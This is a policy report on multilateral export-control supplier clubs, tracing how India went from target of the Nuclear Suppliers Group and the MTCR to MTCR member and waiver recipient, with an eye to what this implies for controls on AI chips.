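# Admitting former target states into supplier clubs: India's entry to the MTCR, its failed NSG bid, and what they imply for AI chips

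## What supplier clubs do, and how India became their target

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting states that agree on which sensitive goods and technologies to control and how to license their sale. Each state still issues its own licences. The four main clubs cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological materials, missiles, and conventional arms together with dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have a military use). Governments created or used these clubs to keep technology from particular countries, and India was one of their main targets for about three decades. India joined three of the four clubs between 2016 and 2018. It applied to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in 2016 but has not been admitted.

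This report uses "graduation" to mean a target or importing state becoming a member of a supplier club. Graduation is now an open question for AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run AI models. The United States requires a licence to export chips above set performance levels, and many states that want to buy them have little say in the rules. Whether chip suppliers would gain by admitting these buyers depends a good deal on what membership in a supplier club involves.

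### From licence application to denial notice

Suppose a German engineering firm has a foreign order for a filament-winding machine, which wraps carbon fibre around a form and can make gas cylinders or rocket-motor cases. Germany belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the club that limits the spread of missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. So the firm first checks the MTCR's control list, which covers items that members have agreed to export only under licence. Category I contains complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as engines, and the plants that make them. Category II contains less sensitive and dual-use items, including the winding machine.

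The firm therefore needs a licence. It applies to the German government, because the MTCR leaves every licensing decision to the individual member. The firm might have needed a licence even if the machine had not been on the list. Since 2003, all MTCR members have had to keep "catch-all" controls, which let a government stop an unlisted item that may be meant for a missile programme.

The German official now applies the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*. The official weighs the capabilities and aims of the buyer country's missile and space programmes, how much the machine could add to a delivery system, whether the stated use is believable, and the risk that terrorists get hold of it. If the machine could contribute to a delivery system, the buyer's government must also promise that nobody will modify it, copy it or pass it on without German consent. For a Category I item, the official starts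 from a strong presumption of refusal, whatever the purpose, and cannot license production plants for such items.

Much of this is a judgement about the buying country rather than the item being sold. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials in that club, which covers chemical and biological weapons, also assess how well the buyer's government controls its own exports. They are concerned about diversion, the transfer of an item to a user or country for which it was not licensed. Members may also speed up licensing for destinations with consistently excellent records. A target state therefore has a reason to build good export controls well before a club offers it membership.

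If the official refuses, Germany sends the other members a denial notice so that they do not unknowingly make the same sale. Suppose the buyer then approaches a manufacturer in Italy, also a member. The Italian official finds the notice and must consult Germany before approving the sale. Members call this rule the "no-undercut" policy. In the Australia Group, the duty to consult covers only an "essentially identical" export, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. On that wording, a buyer who orders through a different company falls outside the rule unless the official notices the connection. The duty also lapses when the denial expires or the refusing state withdraws it. According to the *Missile Technology FAQs* of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, catch-all refusals do not trigger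 the duty either, though many countries take them into account anyway.

After consulting Germany, Italy can still approve the sale, because Germany has no veto. The MTCR also has no mechanism for checking compliance, so members who doubt one another's conduct raise it bilaterally. The policy does little more than ensure that undercutting is deliberate and that the other government knows about it. If the buyer goes to a manufacturer in a country outside the club, even this limited constraint is gone, because that country's government has no duty to consult. This is the practical case for admitting any state that has learned to make controlled goods, including one that learned despite the controls.

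### The four clubs and their rules of entry

| Club | Founded | Items covered | Founding members | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plant; dual-use goods with nuclear uses | 7 | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment usable in weapons | 15 | 42 countries and the EU |
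| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones, space rockets and their technology | 7 | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, including electronics | 33 | 42 |

The Australia Group was formed after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group* (Wong, 2025) records that it had grown from 15 countries by 2025, and its membership was unchanged in June 2026 (Australia Group, 2026). The G7 countries founded the MTCR. The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 states, including Russia, and had 42, including India, by 2025 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). BIS names the MTCR, the NSG and the Australia Group as the clubs with a no-undercut policy. This matters for chips because Wassenaar, whose list covers electronics, is not among them.

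The guidelines of all four clubs are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and members carry them out through their own laws. Neither the NSG nor the MTCR has a formal secretariat. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the NSG's papers, and the French foreign ministry distributes the MTCR's.

The clubs' obligations are loose, but entry is strict because all four follow the consensus rule, under which any member can block a decision, including the admission of a new member. In the Australia Group, as the WTO describes the procedure, an interested country writes to the chair, who consults the members and puts the request on the agenda of the next meeting. Outsiders may never learn who objected or why, because the members deliberate in confidence; the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes strict secrecy at Wassenaar too. Admitting a country also gives it a veto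 over later applicants.

A state that cannot join a club, or does not want to, can become an adherent by declaring unilaterally that it will follow the club's rules. To become an NSG adherent, a state writes to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. According to the NSG's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), members do not verify the declaration, and it brings no rights or privileges, though they will count it in the state's favour if it later applies to join. Adherents have no vote on the control list and take no part in members' discussions of procurement and refusals. The MTCR's guidelines allow members to share information with any government that applies the same rules, but only as they see fit.

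Adherence is uncommon at the Australia Group, where Albania and Montenegro adhered in 2025, the first to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier.

A member, then, has a vote, a veto and a flow of information, but no right to buy other members' technology. MTCR members have explicitly agreed that membership carries no such right, and their guidelines make no distinction between exports to members and exports to outsiders. A state that joins in the hope of freer supply is relying on other governments to view it more favourably.

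### The 1974 test and the founding of the NSG

India's history as a target starts with a reactor that Canada agreed in the 1950s to supply for peaceful research. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India irradiated uranium in the reactor, separated the plutonium from the spent fuel, and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974. The Indian government called the device peaceful. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, thinks the Canadian agreement may have left room for that description. The American agreement left no such room, and the State Department had told its embassy in India four years before the test that it considered a peaceful explosive equivalent to a weapon.

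Weeks after India's 1974 nuclear test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The minister asked how anyone could stop the technology from spreading, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

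The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, and all other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India never joined. The treaty also left gaps in export controls. Exporters who belonged to it had formed the Zangger Committee to decide which goods should require inspection, but the committee's list covered equipment and materials, not technology. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty or join the committee, and other suppliers feared that it would undercut them. In March 1974, two months before India's test, US officials had proposed talks among suppliers of the most sensitive technology. The test brought this existing concern to the attention of senior leaders.

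Kissinger chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters over a large public conference. Seven governments met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had been hard to persuade, and Japan and West Germany were unlikely to come without it. French diplomats said they did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or to be isolated and pressed to accept other countries' policies. France agreed to take part after Kissinger promised that the group would decide everything by consensus.

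The consensus rule of the NSG thus began as a concession to a state that had not signed the NPT. As a result, the guidelines were set on what the National Security Archive describes as a "lowest common denominator" basis. Canada wanted to require full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all nuclear material in a buyer's country and not only of the imported items. France was opposed, so the condition was left out. The guidelines that the seven approved that autumn called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the two routes to bomb material, and listed goods that would require IAEA inspection. George Vest, a senior State Department official, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons with its own resources, which India was already able to do.

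### Tighter controls, 1992 to 1998

The NSG published its guidelines in 1978 and then stopped meeting until 1991, unable to agree on the next step. In those years a member could still sell India a reactor if the IAEA inspected that reactor, regardless of what India did in its other facilities.

Around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War, the discovery of how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had advanced revived the group. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had bought dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not cover. At Warsaw in 1992, the members added a dual-use list and a system for exchanging denial notices. Following a recommendation from the 1990 NPT review conference, they also made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. India, which had never joined the NPT, counted as one because it had first tested a nuclear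 device after the treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. To qualify for these exports, it would have had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those used for weapons work.

Enforcement was uneven, as one would expect when each state makes its own licensing decisions. Hibbs recounts that Russia supplied fuel for an Indian power plant after 1992 and dismissed other members' objections, arguing that a plant without fuel would be a safety risk. The condition still generally held until the members exempted India from it in 2008.

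Also in 1992, the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency, the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), and the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. ISRO had contracted with Glavkosmos for cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to build more. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and India wanted them to lift heavy satellites. The United States acted under its own law, using the MTCR's control list as the standard. *India's Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Nayan and Kolås, 2016) describes the sanctions as "under MTCR", but the MTCR itself does not impose sanctions, and neither India nor Russia was then a member.

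By that standard, the American case was fairly strong. Category I covers space rockets as well as ballistic missiles, rocket engines are among the listed subsystems, and members treat the technology for making an item as strictly as the item itself. India could point out that MTCR members say the guidelines are not designed to impede national space programmes, and that a rocket makes a poor missile if its fuel must be kept extremely cold and loaded shortly before launch. But the assurance about space programmes applies only where a programme "could not contribute" to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction, and India was building missiles and space rockets at the same time. Almost any transfer could fail that test. In 1993 Russia agreed with Washington to deliver engines but withhold the technology for making them, and India spent about two decades developing its own engine. Russia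 joined the MTCR in 1995.

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons again, Pakistan followed within weeks, and both declared themselves nuclear-armed. The NSG held a special meeting in Vienna that October, where members discussed the tests and reaffirmed their guidelines, but as a club it could do little else. National governments responded more forcefully, above all the United States, where the law required President Clinton to cut off most aid, end arms sales and oppose loans to India from international lenders. In November the Commerce Department added many Indian organisations to its Entity List, including units of the atomic energy, defence research and space agencies. An entity listing applies to the buyer rather than the goods, so American exporters then needed a licence to send a listed laboratory even ordinary items that other Indian customers could buy freely. President George W.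 Bush waived the sanctions in September 2001 and his administration took many of the organisations off the list, but nuclear, missile and space establishments stayed on it.

### India's case against the clubs

Indian governments made the same argument against all this for some thirty years. It started from the NPT, which recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in 1964, could therefore join and keep its weapons, as it did in 1992, but India could join only by disarming. Indian leaders called this discrimination by rich, technologically advanced states against poor ones. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, titled an essay in *Foreign Affairs* "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

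In this argument, the supplier clubs were the treaty's enforcers. India had exercised its right not to sign, but the suppliers applied the treaty's categories to it anyway, under rules they had written in private. They also sold the technology. This led to the charge, in Hibbs's summary, that the NSG was an "unjust cartel" and non-proliferation a cover for advanced states to deny technology to others. French diplomats, themselves from a supplier state, had used the word "cartel" before the group first met.

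The Nuclear Suppliers Group rejects the charge of discrimination, arguing that members who import nuclear goods, as most do, must give the same assurances as everyone else. It adds that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes closed to inspectors. Both points may well be true, but they do not answer India's objection to having separate rules for non-nuclear-weapon states. The full-scope condition applies only to those states, so the five recognised nuclear powers can keep military facilities closed to inspectors and still import. The NSG concedes more about the secrecy of its rule-making. Its members say they understand why outsiders resent requirements set without their participation, but deny wanting to deprive them of nuclear technology.

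However, India's argument about who may have nuclear weapons also has a gap, because it doesn't address the suppliers' narrower original complaint. India had acquired a reactor and heavy water on peaceful terms and used them to make an explosive, which violated the explicit terms of at least the American agreement. A supplier with no opinion on whether the NPT was fair would still have had reason to attach tougher conditions to the next sale. Even the Indian analyst Arka Biswas traces the NSG to some nations' view that the treaty alone could not manage nuclear exports.

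At this stage India objected that the clubs had no right to set such rules, and it was not asking to join them. Its attitude began to shift only in the 2000s, as it sought closer ties with Washington. China joined the NSG in 2004, and because the group admits members by consensus, any later Indian application would need China's agreement.

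## The 2008 nuclear waiver: access in exchange for commitments

India's return to nuclear trade began as a deal with one supplier, the United States. In Washington on 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush told Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and friendly governments to change the NSG's rules. According to Hibbs, his administration saw a democratic and increasingly powerful India as a counterweight to China.

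In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Singh agreed that India would take on the responsibilities of "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology" and receive the same benefits. He made seven commitments about India's own conduct and agreed to work with Washington towards a treaty that would end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. India did not have to join the NPT, give up its weapons or stop making material for more of them.

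### India's seven commitments

| Commitment | What India did | New in July 2005? | Can India reverse it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate civil from military facilities | Published a plan in March and May 2006; completed its list of reactors in 2014 | Yes | Not for facilities already under safeguards | Only on the civil side |
| Put civil facilities under IAEA safeguards | Signed an agreement in February 2009, in force that May | For eight reactors; earlier agreements covered six | Not without the IAEA | Yes |
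| Sign an Additional Protocol | Signed in May 2009, in force July 2014 | Yes | Not freely, as it is a legal agreement | In part |
| Continue the moratorium on nuclear tests | Has not tested since 1998 | No | Yes, at any time | Yes, from seismic records |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | Kept to its existing policy | No | Yes | Barely |
| Secure sensitive technology through a comprehensive export control law | Passed a law in May 2005 | No, the law was two months old | Only through parliament | The law, yes; enforcement, in part |
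| Align with and adhere to MTCR and NSG guidelines | Aligned its control lists by 2006 | In part | Yes | The lists, yes; licensing decisions, no |

Separating civil from military facilities was the hardest of these commitments to carry out, because India's weapons work had grown out of its power programme and shared sites and staff with it. The Indian government insisted on deciding alone which facilities were civil. *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006) kept a facility off the civil list if inspecting it would harm national security, or if it was inside a larger strategic site, even if it did no strategic work itself.

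India then had 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, not counting breeders. It declared 14 of them civil, to be placed under safeguards in stages between 2006 and 2014, and kept the other eight outside safeguards. Earlier agreements already covered six of the 14, so the plan added eight, all Indian-built reactors of 220 MW each. By the government's figures, the share of nuclear generating capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%. India also withheld its two fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, arguing that the technology was still at the research stage. It agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, and did so in 2010.

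The plan set a minimum for safeguards as well as a schedule. India promised to put all future civil reactors under safeguards, but kept the sole right to decide which reactors were civil. In 2017 and 2018 it added four reactors then under construction, two of its own design and two Russian. Eight operating reactors remained outside safeguards, the same number as in 2006.

Under the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), India alone decides which facilities to list for safeguards, but safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. This rule is stricter than the one for the five recognised nuclear powers, whose voluntary agreements with the IAEA let them take facilities off the list. Plutonium produced in a listed reactor also stays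 under safeguards after it leaves, and a reprocessing plant that handles it is subject to inspection while it does so.

Indian officials described the agreement differently at home. Its preamble says that India may take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stop, but doesn't define them. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Atomic Energy Commission, stressed that permanent safeguards rested on permanent supplies, which suggested that the safeguards could end if the supplies did. An IAEA source told the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, that a preamble creates no rights or obligations. The operative text supports the IAEA's reading. But as the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink* records, the two sides never publicly stated a common position, so the question would reopen if fuel supplies were cut off.

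An Additional Protocol normally gives inspectors more information and access to places a state has not declared, so they can look for hidden weapons work. That purpose hardly applies to a state with an open weapons programme. India's version mainly requires it to report nuclear exports and does not give inspectors the wider access.

The promises about testing and technology transfers required little change from India, because it was already keeping them. Pranab Mukherjee, then external affairs minister, told parliament that India had a sovereign right to test and would use it if the national interest required. The only restraint on testing was a moratorium that India had declared on its own. India also described its refusal to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology as existing policy. The suppliers were asking India to continue both policies, and could check that it did only through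 their own intelligence.

The export control law was more plausibly a real change, even though it came before the joint statement. Parliament passed the Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems Act in May 2005. The Act made it an offence to export any item, listed or not, knowing that the buyer intended it for such weapons or for missiles to carry them, and it extended controls to brokers and to goods in transit. This gave India the catch-all power that MTCR members already had. American pressure was not the only cause, since a UN Security Council resolution of April 2004 had obliged every state to adopt laws of this kind.

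By 2006 the government also described its control lists as aligned with those of the NSG and the MTCR. Anyone could check this by comparing the lists, but the suppliers had only India's word that it applied the guidelines when deciding licence applications, as with any adherent.

### From the American draft to the final text

The United States could not deliver its side alone. Only the NSG's members, then 45, could lift the full-scope safeguards condition for India.

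By the time the NSG considered the waiver, the deal had almost brought down Singh's government. The communist parties he relied on in parliament opposed closer ties with Washington, and the main opposition party argued that the deal would cripple India's weapons programme. Singh survived a confidence vote on 22 July 2008 by 275 to 256. The close vote left Indian negotiators little room to accept conditions, especially any that would end trade if India conducted another nuclear test. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August.

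On 6 August, the United States sent a draft to Germany, which chaired the NSG. An earlier American version, from March 2006, would have allowed a sale only if the supplier was satisfied that India "continues to fully meet" its commitments. The new draft dropped this condition. Members would take note of India's commitments in one paragraph and permit trade in the next, without making trade depend on the commitments. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association obtained and published the text. In *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, Kimball (2008) also objected to a line providing for India's "participation" in decisions on future changes to the guidelines, which he thought would in effect give a non-member a veto.

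Members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August and reportedly proposed more than 50 amendments. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised the most serious objections, and Canada and Japan reportedly backed some changes. The main proposals were to end trade if India conducted a nuclear test, ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India, require an Additional Protocol, and review India's conduct regularly.

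Some of these demands were close to American law, which put the administration in an awkward position. Under the Hyde Act of 2006, American nuclear trade with India was to stop if India tested a nuclear device. The administration was therefore asking other suppliers to accept looser terms than Congress had set for American companies. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, warned that this would put American companies at a disadvantage.

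A revised draft on 31 August added that members would tell each other about their dealings with India, and that any member could call for consultations if circumstances required. Kimball (2008), in *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called both changes cosmetic, since the guidelines already allowed members to meet after a nuclear test. When the group reconvened on 4 September, more than a dozen states were still trying to block approval, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US India nuclear agreement approved by 45 nation group*.

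On 5 September, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated the country's moratorium on nuclear testing and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first (Mukherjee, 2008, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*). He also promised that India would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology and would sign an Additional Protocol. Although none of these commitments was new, a European diplomat told Siddharth Varadarajan, an Indian journalist reporting from Vienna, that the statement was the turning point. It gave reluctant governments a fresh public assurance to cite, and India did not have to accept a condition in return.

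India was not in the room, but it negotiated the text through the Americans. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) describes how, on the last day of talks, small committees drafted language and the Americans took it to the Indian delegation, which accepted, altered or rejected it. India approved a final version shortly before 11.30 that night. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still objected, and the Chinese delegates said they needed clearance from Beijing. According to Pacific Forum (2019), the main remaining obstacle was whether the text should state that cooperation would end automatically after a nuclear test.

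American and Indian officials then worked on the four governments separately, counting on none of them wanting to be "the last man standing", as one Indian official put it. One European diplomat said that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". China's role is harder to judge. Lewis (2008), an American arms control analyst, wrote that Beijing had apparently tried to block the waiver behind the scenes, and that it stopped only after Bush approached President Hu Jintao directly. In the Indian account, China was the first of the four to agree and New Zealand the last. The NSG adopted the waiver by consensus on Saturday 6 September.

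The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell India reactors, fuel and dual-use goods for use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. Comparing it with the August draft shows what the objectors obtained:

| Issue | American draft, August 2008 | Final text, 6 September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between commitments and trade | Members adopt the policy "in view of" India's steps | Members adopt it "based on" them, "without prejudice to national positions" |
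| A new nuclear test | Routine contact among members | Any member can call a meeting; no automatic end to trade |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | General guidelines apply | An explicit reference to the guidelines that urge restraint; no ban |
| Reporting of sales | None specific to India | Members report approved transfers of nuclear items at each plenary |
| Changes to the guidelines | India's "participation" in decisions | The chair consults India |

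A single sentence first strengthened the link between commitments and trade, then weakened it. "Based on" suggests that trade depends on India keeping its commitments. Indian officials told Varadarajan that the phrase about national positions diluted that link. The phrase came from Argentina and Brazil, which had a separate dispute over whether restricting enrichment technology counts as non-proliferation.

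Several governments tried to settle what an Indian test would mean for the waiver by stating how they interpreted the text. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void", and Japan called an end to trade "the logical consequence". Each government was indicating what it would do itself, but other members did not have to agree. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* points out that a single state could block the group from cutting off trade. The consensus rule that had made the waiver hard to obtain also made it hard to withdraw. Each supplier could still stop its own sales, and American law requires this after a test unless the president intervenes. The effect of a new test would therefore depend on whether Russia, France and the other suppliers also stopped theirs.

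### The dispute over what the suppliers gained

On the day of the decision, Kimball (2008), in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India"*, called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued partly that it was unfair, because non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities in exchange for nuclear trade, and the NSG was now offering that trade to a state that had refused such inspection. India had also tested nuclear weapons and had not signed the treaty banning tests, which 179 other countries had signed. If a large enough country could hold out until the rule was waived, others might expect to do the same.

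The evidence on this point is mixed. China has continued to export nuclear power plants to Pakistan, which has no full-scope safeguards either, over the objections of many NSG members. But Hibbs reports that China justifies these sales by claiming the contracts predate 1992, not by citing India's waiver. The waiver may have weakened the rule in other ways, but no other state outside the NPT has received one.

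Kimball's other main argument was that importing uranium could free India's own supply for weapons. Suppose that India's mines yield 100 tonnes a year and its civil reactors use 60. If imports replace those 60 tonnes, all 100 tonnes from the mines become available to uninspected facilities, even if no imported fuel is diverted. Safeguards cannot prevent this because they apply to the imported fuel, not to the domestic uranium it replaces. Kimball expected Pakistan to respond by making more weapons material too.

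Ashley Tellis, an adviser to the American negotiators, answered that India did not need imports to build as many weapons as it wanted. He calculated that the eight heavy-water reactors outside safeguards could produce more than 12,000 kg of weapons-grade plutonium from India's known uranium reserves, enough for about 2,000 weapons, far more than any Indian analyst had proposed. This is a good reply to the claim that a uranium shortage limited the weapons programme in the long run. It is weaker against the claim about annual supply, because unmined ore cannot meet a reactor's immediate need for fuel.

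The deal put no cap on India's weapons material. Kimball had wanted the NSG to require India to stop producing it, as four of the five recognised nuclear powers said they had done. India's only commitment on production was to work for a treaty that did not yet exist.

Supporters replied that the old rule had not stopped India from building weapons and had kept inspectors out of most of its power reactors. They argued that the waiver would let inspectors see more and that a large nuclear state outside the NPT would be following the suppliers' export rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the deal would bring India closer to the non-proliferation regime as an important partner. Even New Zealand accepted part of this argument. In a government statement carried in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008), its disarmament minister, Phil Goff, acknowledged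 the benefit of wider safeguards and added that India had not been involved in spreading weapons technology to other countries since developing its own.

The supporters' argument about inspections seems weaker than their argument about exports. Inspectors can confirm that the 14 reactors on India's list are not supplying the weapons programme, but India chose the list so that the programme would not need them. The export argument is closer to the purpose of a supplier club. India could make reactors, heavy water and plutonium, and the NPT did not oblige it to control their sale. Its export law, which carried criminal penalties, and its control lists, which matched the suppliers' own, made it less likely that a buyer refused elsewhere could buy from India.

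Still, most of this was in place before the NSG decided. India had passed the law and aligned its lists by 2006, and its export record was already good, according to Goff. The suppliers' main gain in September 2008 was giving India a reason to continue. In exchange, they gave up the full-scope condition, their main source of leverage, without a clear way to restore it.

India's gains were also narrower than the promise of full cooperation suggested. By April 2026 it was importing fuel for 16 reactors, which it could not have done under the old rule. But the 12 reactors it planned to build with American and French companies had still not materialised when Hibbs reviewed them in 2024. Officials in supplier countries told him that the biggest obstacle was India's nuclear liability law, which the NSG did not control and which exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

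### Access without a seat

The waiver let NSG members supply India without making India a member. India had promised to follow guidelines that others would write, and the final text gave it only the right to hear about proposed changes from the chair and to comment on them.

In a joint statement with Singh in New Delhi on 8 November 2010, President Barack Obama said the United States intended to support India's full membership of all four supplier clubs "in a phased manner". India was to adopt the clubs' export control requirements in full along the way. The United States believed India would qualify for the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement under their existing rules once it controlled every item on their lists. Where a club's criteria did not fit India, the United States would encourage members to let the criteria evolve. This mattered most at the NSG, which weighs a candidate's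 standing under the NPT. Each admission also required a consensus of the club's members, which Obama could not promise.

Seven months later, in June 2011, the NSG tightened its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing and made NPT membership a condition for receiving the technology. India could have blocked the change if it had been a member of the group. In 2008, American diplomats had used the prospect of such a rule to persuade other governments not to insist on banning these transfers in the waiver itself. The Indian government protested that the NSG had granted the exemption knowing that India had not signed the treaty, and that the 2008 text remained the basis for trade. The protest had little effect. France later turned down India's request for enrichment items, saying that India had no special right. *Eyes on the Prize* (Hibbs 2018) attributes the refusal to the NPT condition.

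## Joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, 2015 to 2016

When India applied to join the MTCR in June 2015, it had followed the club's rules as a non-member for almost seven years. It declared its adherence in September 2008, days after the NSG adopted the waiver. Varadarajan (2008) found the news in a Bush administration report to Congress before India's foreign ministry had announced it. The report cited Indian letters of 8 and 9 September accepting the NSG and MTCR guidelines. On 10 September, Bush listed India's adherence to both sets of guidelines among the grounds for exempting the nuclear agreement from a requirement of American law (White House 2008).

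Jaswant Singh, who had written "Against Nuclear Apartheid" ten years earlier and now led the opposition in parliament's upper house, said the government had "crippled, forever" India's missile programme. Oneindia's *Another Betrayal by the UPA* (2008), a news report on Singh's statement, wrongly described the MTCR as limiting its adherents to missiles with a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. The two figures define which missiles exporters should almost never sell and do not limit what a state builds for itself.

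Adherence did bring India some benefit from the United States, which began treating it much like an MTCR member five years before it joined. In January 2011 the Commerce Department took nine Indian defence and space organisations, including four ISRO centres, off the Entity List. It also moved India out of the group of countries that American export rules treated as a missile concern and into the group of MTCR members, where India was included "as an adherent" (Federal Register, 2011). This ended some licence requirements tied to rocket and drone projects. American companies still needed a licence to send India missile technology, as they did for every destination except Canada, and to send any item, however ordinary, that they knew would go into a rocket or drone for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

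### What the MTCR asks of a candidate

According to MTCR's *Membership*, members tend to consider whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, whether its commitment has lasted and is likely to last, whether its law puts the MTCR guidelines into effect, and whether it enforces that law well. Sood, a retired diplomat who was India's special envoy on non-proliferation until 2014, adds in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* (2018) that members look at whether the candidate can make or export items on the control list. Sood also notes that the MTCR calls these "factors" and not criteria, so a candidate that satisfies all of them is still not entitled to membership.

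The MTCR's chair handles the club's dialogue with a candidate, teams from four member states visit the candidate's capital, and governments talk to it bilaterally. The MTCR has no observer category, so a candidate cannot sit in on meetings while it waits.

The factors do not include membership of any treaty. No treaty limits missiles as the NPT limits nuclear weapons, and Sood thinks this spared the MTCR the kind of internal argument the NSG has had over India. The factors also do not include any limit on the candidate's own missiles, because the MTCR leaves its members free to develop whatever missiles they like.

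India's missiles were far above the MTCR's threshold of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. The founders chose the payload as the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and the range as the shortest useful distance for a strategic strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Missiles, space rockets and drones with that range but a smaller payload fall into Category II instead of the stricter Category I. India has deployed ballistic missiles that fly more than 1,000 km and has tested others with intercontinental range.

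The threshold became less decisive after members extended the MTCR's purpose to chemical and biological weapons in 1992. These can be much lighter than a nuclear warhead, so many more missiles and drones could carry them. Officials who had checked range and payload now also had to judge what the buyer intended to do.

### The American condition of 1993

American policy was the obstacle to MTCR membership for a state with India's missiles. *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*, by Bertsch and Zaborsky, export control researchers at the University of Georgia, describes how that policy came about. By the summer of 1993, the regime had almost four times as many members as at its founding, and they disagreed about how to treat exports to one another. Some governments were trying to join so they could obtain larger missiles and better technology. The Clinton administration feared that the MTCR would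 become a "missile bazaar".

Tighter rules for trade between members would have addressed this directly, but more than two dozen governments would have had to agree to them. The administration instead attached its condition to admission, because the consensus rule let the United States block a new member on its own.

The White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (27 September 1993) said the United States would support "prudent expansion" of the MTCR to countries that accepted international non-proliferation standards, enforced effective export controls and would "abandon offensive ballistic missile programs". Its goal in South Asia was "capping and eventually rolling back" the nuclear and missile capabilities of India and Pakistan.

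The document gives no range or payload and names no exempt states. According to the Arms Control Association, new members in practice had to give up ballistic missiles above the MTCR threshold unless they were nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The exemption covered Russia and China, since Washington could not realistically expect either to dismantle its nuclear-armed missiles. Argentina, Brazil, Hungary, South Africa and Turkey all joined under the policy, though it required little of some of them.

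Ukraine, which had inherited a large part of the Soviet missile industry, refused. Its government argued that the MTCR was an export control arrangement, not a disarmament agreement, that the condition was discriminatory because it did not apply to every member, and that other members had not endorsed it. In 1998 Washington made an exception for Ukraine, which joined and kept its short-range Scud missiles, although Bertsch and Zaborsky had thought an exception for any country unlikely. To secure South Korea's entry, Washington agreed in 2001 that the country could build missiles with ranges of up to 300 km.

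Both exceptions concerned missiles at or near the threshold. India wanted to join with a nuclear arsenal and the long-range missiles to deliver it, and the NPT did not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. Under the 1993 policy, the United States should have opposed India's application, but Obama promised in 2010 to support it. It is unclear whether Washington formally waived the condition for India or just stopped applying it. The Arms Control Association's account of the policy, reviewed in March 2021, still described the condition in the present tense and listed exceptions for Ukraine and South Korea but not for India.

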